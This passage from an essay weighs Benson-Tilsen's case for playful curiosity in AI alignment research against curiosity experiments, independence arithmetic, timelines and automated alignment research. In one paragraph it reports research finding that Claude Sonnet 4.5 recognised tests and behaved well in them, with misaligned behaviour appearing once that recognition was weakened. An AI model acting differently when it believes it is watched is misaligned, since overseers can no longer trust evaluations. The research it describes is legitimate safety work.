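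Benson-Tilsen adds that play leaves you with questions you wouldn't have thought to set up deliberately, and that these help you connect with new ideas later. He mentions the dozen problems Feynman kept in mind. One of his own questions is how the hollow body of a guitar can make a string louder, when the string's energy already seems to be leaving as sound. A commenter explained at length that the air in the body changes how fast the string gives up its energy, so the string sounds louder but fades sooner. Having the question ready wasn't enough for Benson-Tilsen to understand the explanation right away. He replied that he didn't get it yet and probably wasn't giving it enough attention.

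Experiments on curiosity and memory support a simpler version of this argument. Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*, had people rate how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions. They then scanned 19 people's brains as each person saw a question, waited 14 seconds, and saw the answer. An unrelated face appeared during the wait. About an hour later, participants recalled 70.6 percent of the answers they had been very curious about and 54.1 percent of the others. They were also slightly better at recognising faces they had seen while very curious (42.4 versus 38.2 percent, after correcting for false alarms). The difference in face recognition was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test.

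In a second experiment, Gruber and colleagues waited a day before testing memory. People recalled 45.9 percent of the answers they had been very curious about and 28.1 percent of those they had been less curious about, a gap about as wide as before. The benefit for faces appeared only among faces that people recognised with confidence.

The evidence that curiosity helps people remember answers seems solid. *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* reports that people recalled 63 percent of the answers to questions that made them curious and 40 percent of the rest. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory*, Padulo, Marascia and colleagues (2022) found that both younger and older adults remembered answers and unrelated faces better when they were curious.

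The benefit for unrelated material is more fragile. In *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues (2021) varied how long after the question the face appeared. Among 61 people, curiosity improved memory for the face at a delay of one second but made no significant difference at seven. In a second experiment with 32 people, the advantage was 15.8 percentage points at two seconds and 5.5 at four, and had nearly disappeared by six.

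Gruber also worked on *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (Keller, Salvi and colleagues, 2024), in which facts from science, history and English replaced the faces and the effect reversed. Across three versions of the task, with 239 people in total, participants remembered the school facts worse when the accompanying trivia question had made them more curious. The difference was about four or five percentage points. Keller and colleagues suggest that an intriguing question competes for attention with other material of a similar kind.

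People remember what they are curious about, which supports Benson-Tilsen's argument if Arrival can become curious about machine learning. Being curious about octopuses probably won't help Arrival remember a machine learning textbook, and it could interfere if the two come close together. The experiments also tested something quite different from his main claim. The trivia questions came from someone else and were answered within seconds, so they resemble nerdsniping more than play. The researchers compared strong curiosity with weak curiosity, not with a sense of duty. They tested whether people could recall an answer when asked, whereas Benson-Tilsen means ideas that come to mind unprompted, months later, while working on a different problem.

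### Play and effort

Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that busy people have no time for play by saying that many people exert themselves far less than they could. If so, play and work needn't be competing for a fixed supply of effort. Such people lack enough activities that deserve real exertion, and he thinks playful hard thinking is surprisingly good at drawing effort out of people.

But hours are limited even when effort isn't. Suppose someone spends fifty hours a week on alignment and thinks hard for twenty of them. If play turns five idle hours into hard thinking, alignment loses nothing. If it takes five of the twenty, alignment loses a quarter of that person's hard thinking. Benson-Tilsen's argument shows that the first outcome is possible, but not that it is usual. Which outcome occurs also depends on why people hold back. A bored person may have effort to spare, but thinking hard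 about gutters may make a tired person more tired.

There is some evidence that interest and outside goals can work together. A meta-analysis of forty years of research, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), found that both help predict how well people do. But it covers only interest in the task people are performing, not time spent on something else.

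Benson-Tilsen says least about people who already work close to their limit. One commenter thought that some urgent thinking is good and that people suited to it can reasonably choose to play less. Benson-Tilsen answered "Definitely" and told the story of Alice and Bob, hoping that people like Bob will learn to resist the pressure to be intense instead of pressing people like Alice to relax.

This concession means that the essay's advice doesn't apply equally to everyone. Newcomers also have to work out whether they are like Alice or Bob, and Bob presumably thought he was an Alice when he started. Feeling worse after a few months would be a clue, but he might not get one if the harm can come without symptoms, as it seems to in the dialogue. And if jobs and grants go mainly to people who work like Alice, Bob will need more than confidence to resist working that way too. If the story is right,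 groups whose members openly defend their play should be easier places to work intensely, which someone could check.

### The signpost

At the end of the dialogue, Arrival promises to make an effort to have more fun with maths, and hopefully to learn it more deeply. "That seems useful," Arrival says. Tsvi replies, "Ack." Arrival is now playing in order to learn maths more deeply, and will presumably drop any playful thought that doesn't seem to help. Tsvi is partly responsible, having just explained how play helps people learn.

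Benson-Tilsen answers that those explanations are meant as a signpost from one mood to another, so they have to use the language of the mood you are leaving. If you justify everything by its effect on existential risk, you may be persuaded by hearing that fun helps you learn. Once you are having fun, you no longer need the reason, just as a six-year-old doesn't play to reduce existential risk.

This is consistent, just as a student may go to bed early because of an exam but fall asleep only after they stop thinking about it. Unlike a sleeping student, though, Arrival can check at any moment whether the fun is helping. The commenter who had lost their childhood curiosity first tried to force themselves to think playfully, and found that this made things worse.

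Research on rewards gives the signpost some support. Lehtivuori found that expected rewards reduced later free engagement by 0.41 standard deviations, while unexpected ones made no significant difference. By analogy, discovering afterwards that your play was useful may do no harm. Bardach (2025) argues that motivation based on outside rewards can turn into motivation based on interest, but that incentives may interfere once learning has begun to sustain itself. Bardach also calls for more research on how this happens. Tsvi similarly wants Arrival to use the reason to get started and then let go of it.

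It is less clear what should happen if the play doesn't help. Someone who began playing to learn more deeply will probably look back at some point, and if they see no gain, they have lost their reason for starting. Benson-Tilsen's only remaining argument is then that their life is better with play in it. This was his first argument, and the one least likely to persuade someone ready to make sacrifices. The signpost therefore works best for people who find they want to go on anyway once they have started.

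Benson-Tilsen recognises that the list of justifications carries the same risk. In it he complains that if everything must be explicitly justified by its consequences, a person who wants to do something for other reasons must either lie about the consequences or not do it. A commenter suggested a third option: say that play is fun and therefore good in itself, and also point to the essay. Benson-Tilsen liked the first suggestion but thought pointing to the essay was risky, because trying to justify play that needs no justification implies that it does need one.

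Arrival asks how to try to have fun without trying to have fun. Tsvi suggests that school may have trained Arrival to pretend to enjoy stupid activities, so doing the opposite of what one would do there could help. He also suggests trying a "Do Nothing" meditation, or thinking of fun as something like walking, which people do by instinct.

In the synopsis, Benson-Tilsen recommends a long walk without electronics or managerial duties, both of which would keep bringing goals back to mind. He doesn't promise that anything will happen, but sometimes, after staring at something for a while, he notices that surroundings that had seemed hazy and dull have become sharp. He suggests later comparing this experience with how you engage with more serious things, which brings back some self-monitoring, but only after the walk.

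By staring at wet walls, Benson-Tilsen has partly worked out the shapes that water makes on them. He told a commenter that water from a drainpipe seems to make an A, while water running over the top of a wall makes a V. He suspects that the V forms because water sticks to other water and pulls together as it falls, but he still doesn't understand why drainpipe water spreads out.

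## How new ideas in AI alignment are found

Someone ready to give up a pleasant life for alignment will want to know whether their curiosity helps it. Benson-Tilsen claims that play trains people to find problems and makes their ideas less dependent on other people's, and that groups which punish play lose the creativity they need. He never suggests that thinking about wet walls would help control AGI, and he told a commenter that the essay doesn't recommend maths on the grounds that it is useful for alignment. Readers have to infer most of what play means for alignment, or take it from his other writing.

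### Finding the problem

In a textbook exercise, someone has already stated the problem and decided which quantities matter and what would count as an answer. A person curious about a strange wave in a gutter must first work out what is strange about it. Benson-Tilsen thinks people get very little practice at this when they learn what others tell them to learn, and that pre-paradigm fields, which have not yet agreed on their basic concepts, problems and methods, need this skill most. The dozen problems that Feynman kept in mind illustrate the benefit of already having a problem when a useful trick turns up. As the story usually goes, he tried every new trick he heard about, wherever it came from, on each problem, and occasionally one worked.

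Benson-Tilsen considers alignment a pre-paradigm field. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers that they can't read up on what the problems are, because no adequate list exists. He thinks researchers have barely begun to investigate questions as basic as what values are. He compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, is like learning to grind stone, which could eventually lead to lenses. Most of the abstract theory of agents is like mathematicians "screwing around", who would eventually develop the calculus a rocket needs, but only after a very long time.

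Benson-Tilsen thinks basic concepts are missing because a mind capable of great discoveries may also change how it thinks. For example, an AI might assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them as evidence comes in. Its beliefs change constantly, but its rules for updating them seem fixed, so a designer might hope to build safety into those rules. Benson-Tilsen expects a highly capable mind to overturn the rules too. To ensure that such a mind never kills everyone, a designer would have to know what kind of property survives changes this deep. He thinks the field hasn't faced this question. One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself so thoroughly, and another found the argument too unclear to analyse.

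Even if he is right, that shows only that alignment needs new concepts, which people might find without playing. His own later advice is mostly about deliberate work. He tells beginners to invent complete designs for safe AGI and then find the fundamental reason each one fails, which counts as urgent real thinking under the essay's definitions. He recommends doing this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

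### Twenty researchers and one idea

Benson-Tilsen also argues that following your sense of fun leads you to think about things that others aren't, which helps humanity as a whole. He calls this decorrelation.

Suppose alignment needs a certain idea, and each of 20 researchers has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If they have all read the same things and reason in the same way, they succeed or fail together, so the group's chance is also 5 percent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Independence can be worthwhile even if it makes each person much less likely to succeed. The group would still have a 5 percent chance if each person's chance fell to about 0.26 percent, about a twentieth of the original figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.0026)^20 ≈ 0.05.

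An independent researcher adds more to a group's chance when the others think alike. If 19 researchers think alike and one is independent, the group's chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, compared with 5 percent if all 20 think alike. Even if play reduces the independent researcher's own chance to 1 percent, the group's chance is still almost 6 percent. If the other 19 are already independent of one another, a twentieth independent researcher adds less than two percentage points.

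Real researchers are only partly independent. Suppose the 20 work separately but share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, none of them can find the idea. If each person's overall chance is still 5 percent, the group's chance falls from 64 to 44 percent. Benson-Tilsen warns newcomers about deferring to other people's assumptions, because background assumptions steer what people go on to investigate "independently", sometimes for years. Having different hobbies won't necessarily expose a shared assumption. He also warns against questioning assumptions just to be different. People who ask "what even is alignment?" are often choosing the easiest thing to doubt, and so avoid learning what earlier researchers found.

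The calculation also leaves out what happens after someone has the idea. Other people still have to recognise it and develop it, which may be easier for a group with common concepts. Benson-Tilsen himself complains that alignment researchers don't build on what others have learned. Some research also depends on many observations rather than one idea. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes observing how current AI systems behave, which many people can do at once, from conceptual work, where each step may have to wait for the one before. Twenty people with the same training can make far more observations than one person can. Finally, thinking about octopuses may not give anyone even a 0.26 percent chance of finding an idea that alignment needs.

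### Groups built on deference

Benson-Tilsen expects groups that punish play to be bad at achieving worthwhile goals, because they cut off the creativity that solves new problems. He adds that a group can look powerful and attract people simply because it is dominant. His argument about play applies only to goals that require new ideas. A vaccination campaign, for example, can succeed with workers who mostly follow instructions. If alignment is as poorly understood as he thinks, it will require new ideas.

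Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, or more if they make progress. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, except perhaps some people who ended up at MIRI, including himself. At least some of them had jobs unrelated to AI safety. He speculates that people who try this usually adopt the opinions that go with their job and lose the energy or motivation for original work. Another option is to pay newcomers for one to four years of original investigation, which he admits is expensive.

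Some researchers credit play with their best work. The commenter who spent six months following whatever was fun after learning about GPT-3 is apparently janus, who described that period in an appendix to a proposal for using language models to extend human thinking. Janus says the play produced ideas and skills other researchers lacked, while two years of working mostly out of duty harmed both productivity and judgement. The commenter who reflexively checks every idea for impact had their best ideas when they felt unusually little guilt or obligation. They pointed out that even very useful ideas look unpromising at first, so the reflex makes people give up on them too soon. These accounts make the mechanism plausible, but people who played for six months and found nothing had less reason to comment.

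The machine learning researcher Leo Gao gives similar advice for researchers who already have good intuitions. Gao thinks they are most productive when they forget about the eventual paper and run experiments that satisfy their curiosity. A newcomer like Arrival doesn't have those intuitions yet. Gao recommends that people early in their careers choose work that motivates them and teaches them a lot over work that seems most important but is beyond their skills.

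### Testing ideas early

Many alignment researchers would tell Arrival to start running experiments. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes newcomers who read a few papers, form an ambitious hypothesis and plan for months, then discover that the components don't work. LawrenceC made the same mistake, spending a month on neural networks that treated sentences as trees because language seemed clearly tree-shaped. A few small tests would have shown much sooner that the idea was wrong.

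For LawrenceC, touching reality means getting feedback that can correct an idea, either from an experiment or from trying to prove theorems about it. Benson-Tilsen got this kind of feedback when he put his foot in the gutter to see what the wave would do. A quick test can also make someone less dependent on other people's opinions, which is one of the benefits Benson-Tilsen expects from play. LawrenceC once spent several months on a project using Bayesian neural networks, partly because eminent professors had published impressive results with them. A colleague later found that many of the algorithms often failed on toy problems.

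By December 2024, LawrenceC no longer actively recommended "Please don't throw your mind away", because the field had moved so far towards experiments that fewer people needed its advice. One reason for the shift was that Anthropic had become the central place for safety researchers, and junior applicants knew they had to be able to produce machine learning results quickly. If newcomers all respond by learning the same methods, someone who works differently adds more than they would have when Benson-Tilsen wrote the essay.

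Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a more recent case for experiments. The interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They improved its scores on standard measures but couldn't tell from those scores whether the method was useful. They learned far more by trying it on practical tasks. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task on today's models that would show progress on a problem relevant to AGI. They still see a role for curiosity, which they call "a double-edged sword". They advise researchers to pick a setting likely to matter, explore freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then find a task that confirms what they learned. Researchers who can't find one may extend the period once before moving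 on.

The Google DeepMind team's leading example of useful research nevertheless began with curiosity. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic adjusted the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. The work started when the researchers wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards treating a test as real use. Another group, supervised by Lindsey, spent a month or two exploring what the model's "Assistant" character is before they had a clear goal. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind attributes Lindsey's success partly to excellent taste and early access to new models, and expects that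 many readers lack these advantages.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied with a story about Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In his original version, Galileo impresses the Venetian Senate by using his telescope to spot distant ships, then points it at the sky for no practical reason and discovers the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, edited the story, and said he didn't mean that people should spend all their days on "idle random musings". The corrected story supports curiosity about the great questions of one's field more than curiosity about everyday things like gutters.

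A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whom others address as Richard, argued that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both can be right, since the disagreement is about whether small steps will be enough for alignment. Famous successes can't settle that, because they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere.

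Another commenter raised a more serious worry, that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years. If so, encouraging safety researchers to follow their curiosity could do harm as well as waste time, because someone who plays with learning algorithms might find a way to build AGI sooner. Richard answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside to improve measurable performance. He admitted that it is easy to make such a theory fit the history afterwards. Benson-Tilsen's essay doesn't address this danger, although curiosity about its examples of octopuses and wet walls is unlikely to speed up AI.

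### Emergencies and timelines

Benson-Tilsen calls play a long-term investment in deep understanding, so it may not help if AGI arrives in two years. In the essay, he doubts that most people who expect AGI very soon have good reasons. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argues that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years, and that people trying to reduce existential risk focus too much on plans for AGI arriving that soon. He therefore wants some people to work on what would help if AGI took 20 or 50 years, as he explains in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*.

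Google DeepMind's interpretability team is also uncertain about timelines but draws a different conclusion. They think AGI within two to five years is likely enough that they particularly value work that will be useful in that period, since they see short timelines as the most important cases to influence. A researcher who agrees will give less weight to work that takes ten years to become useful, even if AGI could well take longer.

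Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, defends play in a way that depends less on timelines. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well you know what to do. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may do well to skip sleep, while someone with a year should probably sleep as usual. If you will certainly lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it may make sense to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. But if you don't know how to solve the problem, you should mostly protect your general abilities, because they are more likely to be useful than whatever you would gain by sacrificing them.

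Salamon wouldn't be surprised if the greatest danger from AI came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. Her conclusion rests more on the second principle, because she thinks people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. For all she knows, many people who are burning themselves out might contribute at least as much by building general capacities, even over five years. Several people have also told her that effective altruism or AI safety work made them lose the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests.

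But Salamon's two principles interact, because general abilities also take time to become useful. Sleep helps the next day, while a deep understanding of geometry may take years to help with anything else. As timelines shorten, her argument still supports rest, friendship and time to think, but it gives less reason to pursue the slow benefits that Benson-Tilsen expects from play. It also doesn't apply when people already know what to do, for example when they have to run an established safety test on a short deadline before a company releases a model.

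### When AI does the research

AI agents can now do some of this better-mapped work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents outperformed human researchers, scoring 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

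Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the scores to improve the methods. For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat their best idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20 percent. The agents had an advantage, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. However,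 the agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't get better results. The variety of methods stayed about the same or fell slightly while scores rose. This is evidence against the value of decorrelation when ideas can be scored quickly, since agents can then build on the best one so far. It has less bearing on a pre-paradigm field, because people had already chosen the failures and decided how to measure them before the agents started. Benson-Tilsen thinks people get better at that part of research through play.

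Still, originality may not remain a human strength. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41, and novel methods sometimes performed better too. The agents were given the question, but they came up with unusual methods without a human suggesting them.

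Judging which research is worth doing has proved harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for other human experts. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model did very little thinking, so neither could give a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

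Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed with one another an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement reached 77 percent only after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the confident judgements about proposals with clearly different scores. A single expert's first impression of a project is therefore weak guidance for a newcomer, which supports Benson-Tilsen's warning about deference.

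Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 to run for an hour and paid their human researchers $150. If AI can test measurable ideas this cheaply, people can contribute more by finding questions that nobody has yet learned to measure, as long as they remain better at it. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human judgement. If that happens soon, someone who plays now to get better at finding problems may be training for work that AI will take over before they are ready.
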